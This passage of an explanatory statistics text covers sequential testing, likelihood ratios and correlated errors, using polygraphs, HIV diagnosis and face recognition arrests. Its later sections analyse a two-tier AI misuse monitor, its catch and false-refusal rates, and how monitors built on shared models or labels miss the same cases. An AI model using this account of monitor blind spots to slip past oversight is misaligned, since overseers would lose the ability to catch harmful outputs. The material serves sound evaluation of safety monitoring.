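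Now that the PPV is no longer poor, critics of the annual figures object instead that the Met scanned three million people to find about two thousand, and that eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. The Met replied that the numbers were small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Testing that claim again requires a reference class. If the reference class is all Londoners, 13.5% of whom were Black at the 2021 census, eight out of ten would be very unlikely to arise by chance. However, the Met's cameras did not scan a random sample of Londoners, and an innocent person's risk also depends on how many people of similar appearance are on the watchlist. The 95% interval for the underlying share runs from 44% to 97%, so the Met's reply would hold only if Black people made up roughly half of the faces that could plausibly have set off a false alert. The headline rate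 of 0.0003% cannot be used to check that.

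## Adding tests in sequence

Good estimates of the base rate and the error rates show an organisation how low its PPV is, but they do not raise it. To raise it, the organisation needs more evidence about each case, either from before the detector runs or from further tests on the cases it flags. The odds form of Bayes' theorem treats both kinds of evidence alike. Each piece of evidence has its own likelihood ratio, and the ratios multiply:

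$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

The multiplication is valid if the pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent*, meaning that one result does not help predict another among real cases or among innocent cases. Tests often fail this condition in practice, but the calculations below assume it, so their results are usually an upper limit on what extra tests of a given quality can achieve.

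### Prior evidence works like an earlier test

On the platform discussed earlier, one in ten accounts that users report is a real case. A randomly chosen account has odds of 1 to 9,999 of being a real case, and a reported account has odds of 1 to 9. A report therefore multiplies the odds by 1,111, while a flag from the detector multiplies them by only 90. An organisation that runs its detector only on reported accounts is using two tests, and the users' reports are the stronger one. Like any test, reporting misses cases. If users report 40 of the 100 real cases, the other 60 never reach the detector.

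Lie detection shows how much prior evidence can matter. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. American agencies have used it both to question suspects after an incident and to screen workforces for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee calculated what screening would achieve among 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. This was higher than the research supported. The counts below are the committee's, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

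| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | PPV | Likelihood ratio of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 51 |

With the strict threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but lets eight of the ten spies pass. The committee called this an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening.

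Now suppose that a secret file has disappeared and that one of the four people with access to it took it. Before any of them takes a polygraph test, the odds that a particular one is guilty are 1 to 3. Failing at the lenient threshold raises them to 5 to 3, a probability of 63%, and failing at the strict threshold raises them to 17 to 1, or 94%. The polygraph is the same as before, but the list of people with access has raised the starting odds as much as an earlier test with a likelihood ratio of 333 would have.

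The National Research Council gives no figures for investigations of this kind, but it says they also suit the polygraph better than screening does because their questions are more specific. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear true answer, but an employee asked whether he ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know what counts, and may feel deceptive while telling the truth. All 57 studies the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, so it thought screening was almost certainly less accurate than investigation.

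Simply multiplying the ratios for the four suspects may overstate the evidence, given the finding that truthful people may show the same bodily responses as liars when others believe they are guilty. If so, suspicion raises the polygraph's false positive rate, and a likelihood ratio measured on people under no suspicion is too high for people under heavy suspicion.

### Three tests in a row

In the running example, the detector flags 90 real cases and 9,999 innocent ones. Suppose the organisation gives all of these a second test, which confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the innocent ones. It then gives the confirmed cases a third test, which confirms 90% of the remaining real cases and 1% of the remaining innocent ones.

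| Stage | Cases tested | Real cases left | Innocent cases left | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second test | 10,089 | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Third test | 581 | 73 | 5 | 94% |

The odds form gives the same answer in one line. The likelihood ratios are 90, 18 and 90, so the posterior odds are

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 90 \times 18 \times 90 \approx 14.6$$

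or 94%. No single test in the sequence is remarkable. A lone detector with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate of about 0.0006% to reach the same PPV, and demonstrating a rate that low would take about half a million innocent cases without a single flag.

Together, the three tests miss 27 of the 100 real cases. The detector misses ten, the second test wrongly clears nine more and the third another eight. The sensitivity of the whole sequence is the product of the separate sensitivities, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%, so each added test can only lower it. The PPV does not measure this loss, so an organisation that tracks only the PPV will see every new test as an improvement, even one that wrongly clears half of the real cases.

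More sensitive tests miss far fewer real cases. Three tests in sequence that each catch 99% of real cases miss only about 3% in total.

### Why the cheap, sensitive test goes first

If a case must pass every test, the order of the tests doesn't affect which cases survive, but it greatly affects the total cost. Suppose the detector costs a tenth of a cent per case, the second test ten cents and the third ten dollars. In that order, the organisation spends about $1,000 on the detector, $1,000 on the second test and $5,800 on the third. If it ran the ten-dollar test first, on all million cases, it would spend $10 million on that test alone.

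A short calculation gives the general rule for two tests. Suppose test A costs $c_A$ per case and flags a share $f_A$ of cases, and likewise for test B. Running A first costs $c_A + f_A c_B$ per case, because B sees only what A flagged. Running B first costs $c_B + f_B c_A$. A should therefore go first if

$$\frac{c_A}{1 - f_A} < \frac{c_B}{1 - f_B}$$

Each side is the cost of a test divided by the share of cases it clears, so the test with the lower cost per cleared case should go first. The formula uses the same flag rate for B whether or not A has already run, which is nearly true when almost all cases are innocent. If both tests clear the great majority of cases, the denominators are close to one and the cheaper test goes first.

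Sensitivity matters at this stage because a test that takes few resources to run usually separates real from innocent cases less well than one that takes more. If its threshold for flagging a case is strict, it clears many real cases that the better test would have detected, and nobody looks at them again. A lenient threshold loses few real cases but passes on more innocent ones, which means some extra runs of the next test.

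The polygraph table shows what happens when there is no further test. If an accurate follow-up existed, an agency could choose the lenient threshold, follow up 1,606 people and find most of the spies. Doctors often do this, giving a more invasive or expensive test to people who screen positive. The National Research Council found no such test for the polygraph. It saw good theoretical reasons for combining the polygraph with other screening methods in series but found no serious research on doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), Congress directed the department, which screened staff at its laboratories, to revamp its programme, taking the Council's report into account.

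### All positive or any positive

The sequence above flags a case only if all three tests are positive. An organisation that is more afraid of missing something may instead act if any test is positive. For independent tests with sensitivities $s_i$ and false positive rates $f_i$, the two rules give:

$$\text{all positive:} \quad \text{sensitivity} = \prod s_i, \quad \text{false positive rate} = \prod f_i$$

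$$\text{any positive:} \quad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \prod (1 - s_i), \quad \text{false positive rate} = 1 - \prod (1 - f_i)$$

The next table applies the three tests of the running example to all 1,000,000 cases under each rule, with a two-out-of-three rule for comparison.

| Rule | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three positive | 73 | 5 | 94% |
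| At least two positive | 97 | 1,090 | 8% |
| At least one positive | 100 | 68,898 | 0.14% |

The any-positive rule catches nearly every real case, but its PPV is well below that of the detector alone. The two-out-of-three rule loses only three real cases but requires much more testing than the sequence. Each of the million cases needs at least two tests, because one negative result is no longer enough to clear it.

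Many organisations adopt the any-positive rule without noticing, by running one detector repeatedly. If a detector with a false positive rate of 1% rechecks each account every month and its errors are independent, it will flag 11% of innocent accounts within a year. After 100 checks, it will have flagged 63% of them. The applicants whose five admissions essays each went through a detector faced the same risk on a smaller scale.

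*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) examines surveillance systems that compare people with a very large number of indicators, such as places visited or payments made, and flag anyone who matches enough of them. In one example, the system uses 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% probability of matching by chance, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person matches five indicators on average. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, the probability of matching 15 or more is 0.0226%, which would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. The probability of matching 15 indicators named in advance is far lower, at 0.005¹⁵ or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, but the system accepts any 15 matches, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 indicators from 1,000.

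Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person, which almost any large system will do. Judged by PPV, 226 false alerts per million is quite good. That false positive rate is about 44 times lower than the running example's, and if the system also caught all 100 real cases, nearly a third of its alerts would be right. But in the model, false alerts rise alarmingly fast as indicators are added. If the operator doubles the number of indicators to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the average innocent person has ten chance matches and the system flags about 8% of the population, 83,000 people instead of 226. More indicators create more chances for a coincidental match, so the threshold has to rise with the number of indicators.

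The same arithmetic means that people are more likely to be flagged by mistake when a system holds more data about them. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system raises an alert when a person matches at least three of 100 indicators. Residents of the heavily watched neighbourhood match each indicator by chance 2% of the time, against 0.5% in the other. This fourfold difference produces more than twenty times as many false alerts, about 32,300 against 1,400. Raising the threshold from three to five for everyone would reduce false alerts in both places but increase the ratio between them to about 300 to 1. Setting each person's threshold according to how much data the system holds about them could narrow the gap, but it would also make real cases harder to find among the people with the most data.

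### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A fixed sequence wastes information. In the running example, one negative result on the second test clears a case, although one real case in ten tests negative by chance. During the Second World War, while working on American military problems such as munitions inspection, the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, a procedure for deciding after each result whether to stop or test again.

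1. Choose two tolerable error rates: $\alpha$, the chance of declaring an innocent case real, and $\beta$, the chance of dismissing a real one.
2. Calculate an upper bound $A = (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and a lower bound $B = \beta/(1-\alpha)$.
3. Start with a running ratio of 1 and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new result. For a negative result, this is $(1 - \text{sensitivity})/\text{specificity}$, which is below 1.
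4. Declare the case real if the running ratio reaches $A$, dismiss it if the ratio falls to $B$, and otherwise test again.

Any series of results that takes the ratio up to $A$ is at least $A$ times as likely for a real case as for an innocent one. The share of real cases that end at the upper bound, $1-\beta$, is therefore at least $A$ times the share of innocent cases that end there, $\alpha$. Wald set the two sides equal to get the upper bound, and the same reasoning gives the lower bound.

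Suppose the organisation in the running example can repeat its second test on each flagged case, with fresh and independent errors every time. That test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so a positive result multiplies the ratio by 18 and a negative one by 0.105. With $\alpha$ at 0.1% and $\beta$ at 5%, the upper bound is 950 and the lower bound is 0.05. One case might run like this:

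| Result | Running ratio | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 18 | Test again |
| Negative | 1.9 | Test again |
| Positive | 34 | Test again |
| Positive | 614 | Test again |
| Positive | 11,050 | Declare real |

The fixed sequence would have cleared this case at the negative result. Innocent cases usually end much sooner, about 90% of them after exactly two tests, because two negatives in a row lower the ratio to 0.011, which is below the lower bound.

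The procedure would on average keep 89 of the 90 real cases and about two innocent ones if applied to all 10,089 flagged cases, a PPV of 98%. The fixed sequence kept 73 real cases and five innocent ones. Both of the procedure's error rates are lower than the organisation asked for, because the ratio jumps past a bound instead of landing on it. The procedure needs about 22,500 tests, compared with about 10,700 in the second and third stages of the fixed sequence. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with error rates as low needs fewer results on average, for real or for innocent cases, provided that the results are independent and the tester knows the likelihood ratios.

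Wald's bounds depend on error rates, not the base rate, so they do not guarantee any particular PPV. To guarantee a chosen PPV, an organisation can set the upper bound to the odds it wants divided by the odds it starts with. A PPV of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. A flagged case in the running example starts at odds of 1 to 111, so an upper bound of about 2,110 ensures that any case declared real has at least a 95% chance of being real. Cases that no detector has flagged start at 1 to 9,999 and would need a bound of about 190,000.

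Independence is harder to satisfy here than in the fixed sequence, because the procedure may use the same test five times on one case. Rerunning a classifier on an unchanged conversation will mostly reproduce its first answer, while running it on the account's next conversation is closer to a new test.

### How many positive results are enough

A simpler version of the question asks how many positive results in a row would bring a case to a chosen PPV. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives a formula for this in medical screening. If $\rho$ is the PPV wanted, $\phi$ the base rate, $a$ the sensitivity and $b$ the specificity, the number of positive results needed is

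$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left[\dfrac{\rho\,(1-\phi)}{\phi\,(1-\rho)}\right]}{\ln\left[\dfrac{a}{1-b}\right]} \right\rceil$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The expression inside the upper logarithm is the odds wanted divided by the prior odds, which is the factor by which the evidence has to raise them. The expression inside the lower one is the likelihood ratio of a single positive result. Dividing the logarithms counts how many times one must multiply by the second number to reach the first.

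The running example's detector, with a likelihood ratio of 90, needs 2.05 positive results to reach a PPV of 50%, which rounds up to three. Three are also enough for 95%, and 99% takes four. With the polygraph at its lenient threshold and one spy per 1,000 employees, an employee must fail five tests to be more likely than not a spy, and seven for the probability to reach 95%. The formula doesn't give the share of real cases that would test positive every time. Only a third of spies would fail five polygraph tests in a row, and about a fifth would fail seven.

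Balayla assumes that each repetition has the same sensitivity and specificity and errs independently of the others. He doubts that this holds when the same person repeats the same test under the same conditions soon afterwards, and recommends following up with a different test where one exists. He had no clinical data to check the formula against.

Two of his other conditions need correcting. Repeated positive results push the probability towards 100% whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, not only when the sensitivity is above 50%, as he writes. The strict polygraph threshold catches only 20% of spies, yet a series of positive results from it would still be overwhelming evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, three independent positives also carry the same weight whether or not the tester would have gone on testing people with negative results, which he says is necessary for the results to be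 valid. The tester must still count every result obtained, because someone who repeats a test until it comes out positive and then reports only the positives is back to using the any-positive rule.

### Three reactive tests for HIV

HIV programmes apply an all-positive rule to millions of people. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to recommend diagnosing HIV after two consecutive reactive (positive) tests in countries where more than 5% of people have HIV, and after three elsewhere. Since 2019 it has recommended three in all countries. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) tie the change to the share of people tested who turn out to have HIV, and advise countries to consider a third test as that share falls below 5%.

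Programmes had already found most of the people with HIV, an estimated 86% by 2023, so those who still came for testing were less and less likely to be infected. This lowered the PPV even though the tests had not become worse. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) sets a minimum PPV of 99%, because a false diagnosis can put a healthy person on lifelong medication. The following table comes from its modelled results for 100,000 people tested.

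| People tested who have HIV | PPV, two tests | PPV, three tests | False diagnoses, two tests / three tests | Missed infections, two tests / three tests | Extra cost of three tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 43 / 1 | 100 / 120 | 6.2% |
| 5% | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 45 / 1 | 50 / 60 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 47 / 1 | 10 / 12 | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 91.2% | 99.8% | 48 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 0.1% |

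With two tests, the PPV drops below WHO's minimum at a prevalence somewhere just under 5%, which explains the old dividing line. In a household survey in Nigeria, two tests had a PPV of 94% at a prevalence of 1.4%, which supports the model.

Adding the third test raises missed infections from about 1% of infected people to 1.2% at every base rate in the table. The three tests in the running example missed 27% of real cases, but HIV tests are far more sensitive than the 90% assumed there, so a programme can use three in sequence and still find nearly everyone infected. The third test also roughly doubles the number of inconclusive results, from 41 to 87 per 100,000 people at 1% positivity, and people with those results have to repeat the whole sequence after 14 days.

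It is also cheap, because few people get that far. At 1% positivity, a programme uses about 102,000 kits for the first test, 4,920 for the second and 1,035 for the third. (WHO gives the extra cost at 5% positivity as 2.5%, but the costs in its own table differ by 3.1%.)

WHO warns countries not to confuse this strategy with a tiebreaker, which also uses up to three tests but lets the third decide the diagnosis if the first is reactive and the second is not. If each test has 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a reactive result multiplies the odds of HIV by 49.5 and a non-reactive one multiplies them by about 0.01. When 1% of the people tested have HIV, three reactive results give a probability of 99.9%, while a reactive, a non-reactive and then another reactive result give 20%. A tiebreaker would therefore diagnose HIV in people who probably do not have it. In one study that WHO cites, 123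 of 129 false diagnoses came from a tiebreaker test.

This depends on the three kits not reacting to the same harmless substances in a person's blood, so WHO asks countries to check combinations of products for shared false reactions before buying them. It also recommends that a different health worker repeat the testing before treatment starts, ideally at a different site, because using more kits can't correct a mix-up of blood samples.

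### Two-stage monitors for biological misuse

AI companies face lower base rates and far larger numbers of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes a two-tier monitor that scans conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons, and for dangerous help with hacking. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that check whether a message concerns one of these subjects. The second is a specially trained reasoning model that assigns the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

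The first tier only has to detect whether a conversation is about biology, which is much easier than detecting misuse. Nearly everyone who discusses viruses with a chatbot is a student, a patient or a scientist, so a "biology" flag is very weak evidence of misuse. But it is enough for a first tier, because it lets the expensive reasoning model skip the large number of conversations about other topics.

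The design combines both of the rules described above. In the first tier, some classifiers read the text and others read the model's internal activations, and a flag from any of them sends the message on to the reasoning model. The monitor blocks a response only if both tiers are positive. Suppose each classifier and the reasoning model catch 90% of dangerous messages, with independent errors. One classifier followed by the reasoning model would catch 81%. If a flag from either of two classifiers were enough, they would catch 99% between them, and the whole system would catch 89%. The extra false flags only add computing time, because the reasoning model has to clear them.

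OpenAI reports the monitor's performance for both tiers together and says only that the reasoning model's own performance is comparable to that of GPT-5.5, an earlier release. The combined figure is more useful for judging protection, since a message that the first tier misses never reaches the second, but separate sensitivities would show where the misses occur. Experts checked the test set, which contains borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. Because the set was chosen for difficulty, the results can show how much the monitor catches but not what share of its blocks in ordinary traffic are correct.

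SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, sent Astra a set of biology requests, some of which it thought the system should refuse. The safeguards as a whole, including the model's own refusals, blocked 82.9% of those (the sensitivity) and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, a false positive rate of 4.7%. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the sensitivity was 66.2% and the false positive rate was 1%. Astra's safeguards therefore stop more dangerous requests, but each refusal is weaker evidence that the request was dangerous. The likelihood ratio of a refusal fell from about 66 to about 18. If one biology request in 10,000 were dangerous and the rates carried over to real traffic, about 0.7% of the older system's refusals would have been correct, compared with about 0.2% of Astra's.

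OpenAI does not treat a single block as proof of anything about the user. An account that reaches a certain risk level in monitoring may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human one, so the two tiers are the start of a longer sequence. The company also trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, separately from its classifiers, so that the model and the classifiers are less likely to make the same errors.

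## When two tests make the same mistakes

The calculations for tests in sequence assumed that the second test is no more likely to err on innocent cases the first test flagged than on other innocent cases. This is often untrue. A detector for violent threats will wrongly flag some crime novelists. A human reviewer who sees only the flagged passages reads the same threats without the rest of the novel, and will make more mistakes on them than on innocent messages picked at random. If an organisation measures the reviewer's likelihood ratio on random cases and multiplies it by the detector's, it partly counts the same evidence twice and overestimates the PPV.

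### The formula for shared errors

Suppose the second test in the running example is a human reviewer. In a trial on randomly chosen cases, the reviewer confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the innocent ones, the same rates as the second test had before. But the reviewer confirms 20% of the innocent cases that the detector has flagged. The reviewer therefore confirms about 2,000 innocent cases instead of 500, along with the 81 real ones, and the PPV after review is about 4% instead of 14%.

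Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two tests' false positive rates, and let $f_{12}$ be the share of innocent cases on which both tests are positive. Then

$$f_{12} = f_1 f_2 + \text{cov}_{\text{innocent}}$$

The last term is the covariance of the two results among innocent cases. It is zero if the tests err independently and positive if their false positives tend to occur in the same cases. In the example, both tests are positive on 1% × 20% = 0.20% of innocent cases. The product of the two false positive rates is 1% × 5% = 0.05%, so the covariance is 0.15%. The same formula holds for real cases, with sensitivities in place of false positive rates. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an infectious disease in sheep, uses both versions to combine a blood test with a faecal test.

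The odds form of Bayes' theorem remains exact if the organisation measures each likelihood ratio among the cases that the earlier tests flagged. The reviewer's ratio is then 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 instead of 18. The reviewer also passes more innocent cases to the third test. If that test still confirms only 1% of the innocent cases it receives, it confirms 20 instead of five, and the final PPV falls from 94% to 78%.

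When false positives are rare, even a small correlation between two tests' false positives can multiply the number they share. The correlation is the covariance divided by $\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)f_2(1-f_2)}$. Here, a covariance of 0.15% gives a correlation of only 0.07, where 0 means no association. The next table shows the effect on shared false positives in the running example.

| Correlation among innocent cases | Innocent flags the reviewer confirms | Innocent cases left | PPV after review |
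| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 500 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 9% | 930 | 8% |
| 0.07 | 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 5,900 | 1.3% |
| 0.44 (the maximum) | 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the reviewer confirms every false flag and wrongly clears nine real cases. The review therefore does slight harm, lowering the PPV below the detector's 0.9%. In every row, the reviewer's false positive rate on randomly chosen innocent cases is still 5%, so the trial on random cases would not reveal the differences between rows.

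Dependence among real cases helps the organisation under an all-positive rule. If the reviewer recognises the same obvious cases as the detector, the reviewer misses fewer than nine of the 90. But even if the reviewer missed none, the PPV in the third row would rise only from 3.9% to 4.3%. Shared false positives also help under an any-positive rule, because when two tests wrongly flag the same person, only one person is affected instead of two. The earlier figure of 11% of innocent accounts flagged after a year of monthly checks is therefore too high for a detector that tends to repeat its mistakes.

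The effect can be large in medical testing. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed data from patients in Oxford who had symptoms of possible bowel cancer and twice took a test for blood in the faeces. Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of these patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. The second test was positive for 49% of the patients with a false positive on the first, compared with only 4% of the other patients without cancer. One likely reason is that harmless conditions such as haemorrhoids can cause lasting or recurrent bleeding.

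Eight of the ten patients with cancer tested positive twice. In all, 71 patients had two positive results, so 11% of them had cancer. If the tests' errors had been independent, it would have been 8 of 19, or 42%. The first test alone had a PPV of 6.5%, so repeating it helped, but far less than multiplying the likelihood ratios would suggest. These PPVs are rough because there were only ten cancers, but the count of shared false positives is much more reliable.

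### How reviewers handle an algorithm's false matches

Face recognition allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch the false matches that commercial algorithms make. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the study.

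The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on 2,290 good-quality photographs of 2,087 people, making almost nine million comparisons. For each algorithm, they found the four similarity-score thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 pairs of strangers. After removing twins, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each of the three intervals between these thresholds. They also added the three lowest-scoring true matches above each algorithm's strictest threshold.

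The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in comparing faces. Each saw the 12 pairs from one algorithm, one at a time and in random order, and rated them on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. The last column below is the share of true matches that reviewers accepted, 67%, divided by the share of false matches they accepted. The middle row is calculated from the study's other statistics.

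| Interval (false matches per comparison of strangers) | False matches that reviewers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 3.2 |

The more strongly an algorithm was mistaken, the more often people made the same mistake. Both judge by visible features, so strangers who look alike enough to pass an algorithm's strict threshold are also hard for people to tell apart. If half of the matches awaiting review were true, a reviewer's acceptance would raise the probability that a match is true from 50% to 89% in the lowest interval, but only to 76% in the highest.

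Edakoth and colleagues' figures show that the share of false matches reviewers detected fell from about 92% to 79%, so the share they missed more than doubled. At one point the paper mistakenly says that the detection rate itself fell by more than half.

This is not a reason to lower the threshold, because each stricter threshold cuts the number of false matches tenfold, while the share of them that reviewers accept rises by much less. The totals below apply the study's acceptance rates to a million comparisons of strangers.

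| Threshold set at | False matches sent to review | False matches surviving review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 |

The strictest setting in this table leaves about a thirtieth as many errors as the most lenient one, although reviewers are more than twice as likely to accept each false match that reaches them. The algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches at any of these thresholds, so the stricter setting loses few true matches when the photographs are this good. The reviewers were a greater risk to sensitivity because they rejected a third of the true matches, although those matches were unusually hard.

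The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but reviewers caught some algorithms' errors better than others'. In the highest interval, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from the two algorithms they did best with and about 29% of those from the one they did worst with. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should check how well humans catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. This is sensible, but the evidence for a real difference between these products is thin, because each figure rests on three pairs of faces. When 200 people judge the same three pairs, we learn accurately how hard those pairs are, but we learn little about how hard the algorithm's other errors would be to catch.

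The small number of pairs also limits the other results. There were 39 different pairs, and the researchers deliberately chose the hardest in each interval, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. Two other features may have made errors less common than they would be in practice. The photographs were sharp, frontal and evenly lit, unlike most surveillance footage, and the reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided, whereas reviewers at work usually do and may defer to it. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more inclined to answer "different". They compared pairs of photographs rather than the lists of candidates that police searches produce, and trained examiners would probably have done better. The rise in errors from the lowest interval to the highest is more reliable than any single percentage.

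### Photo line-ups after a face recognition search

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. Police had run an image from the shop's surveillance video through a face recognition system, which wrongly suggested Williams. A detective then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the video. The ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams, writes in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that neither the search result nor the line-up was reliable. His lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate who approved the arrest warrant by leaving facts out of the application.

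The match and the identification both measured Williams's resemblance to the man in the video, so together they gave the police only one piece of evidence against him.

A line-up can be a useful test when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when he is in the line-up. An innocent man suspected because his car was parked nearby looks no more like the culprit than the other men do, so the witness might pick him 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of an identification is then 8. Now suppose police found the suspect by using an algorithm to search millions of photographs for the face most like the culprit's. Even if he is innocent, he probably resembles the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does. The witness might pick him 60% of the time, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 1.3. These percentages are invented,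 but the ratio would fall with any realistic ones.

A larger database makes this worse. Florida's police search a system with about 40 million mugshots and driving licence photographs. At a threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, one search would produce about 40 innocent candidates who all look very much like the person in the image. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent.

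Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, and to change its rules. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely on the basis of a face recognition result, or of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
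- They may not hold a line-up on the strength of a face recognition lead unless independent and reliable evidence also links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The first two rules deal directly with conditional dependence, since they stop police from counting a search and the line-up built on it as two findings. However, the line-up still depends on the search as much as before. A suspect whom an algorithm found because he resembles the culprit still resembles him after police discover that he once worked at the shop, so a witness who picks him out adds little. Such a case has to rest mostly on the other evidence.

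The latest ruling on the subject concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. Meredith held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The ruling does not settle whether the detective relied on the face recognition match alone, as Osorio claims. Osorio also says the Florence police already had a policy of treating face recognition only as a source of leads, which, if he is right,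 did not prevent his arrest.

A search can also lead to the wrong person when the algorithm has made no mistake. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a supermarket manager whose Facebook photographs a sex offender had copied and used on a dating app. An undercover officer received the photographs, and police arrested the manager after a search led to him. Because the photographs did show the manager, a second algorithm, a trained face examiner and a line-up would all have given the same result. Police had wrongly assumed that the man in the photographs was sending the messages. Records of who had used the account might have exposed that error.

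Such cases do not show how often face recognition leads to wrongful arrests, because the number of searches that led to arrests and the number of mistakes that never became public are unknown. *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* (Common Dreams, June 2026) reported that at least 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after an incorrect result.

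### AI monitors with shared errors

An AI company can easily build the same problem into its monitoring. Suppose one language model flags conversations and a second model checks the flags. If both come from the same base model, they may misread the same sarcasm or technical jargon. If the company trained both on the same labelled conversations, both may also have learned the labellers' mistakes. For instance, if the labellers marked dark fiction as abuse, the first model will flag novelists' conversations and the second will confirm those flags.

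Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that the failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

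These figures are slightly the wrong measure for monitors. A monitor's answer is either "flag" or "no flag", so two monitors that are both wrong about a case always agree. Two studies from 2026 measured how often monitors are wrong about the same cases, which is what matters here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes:

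$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

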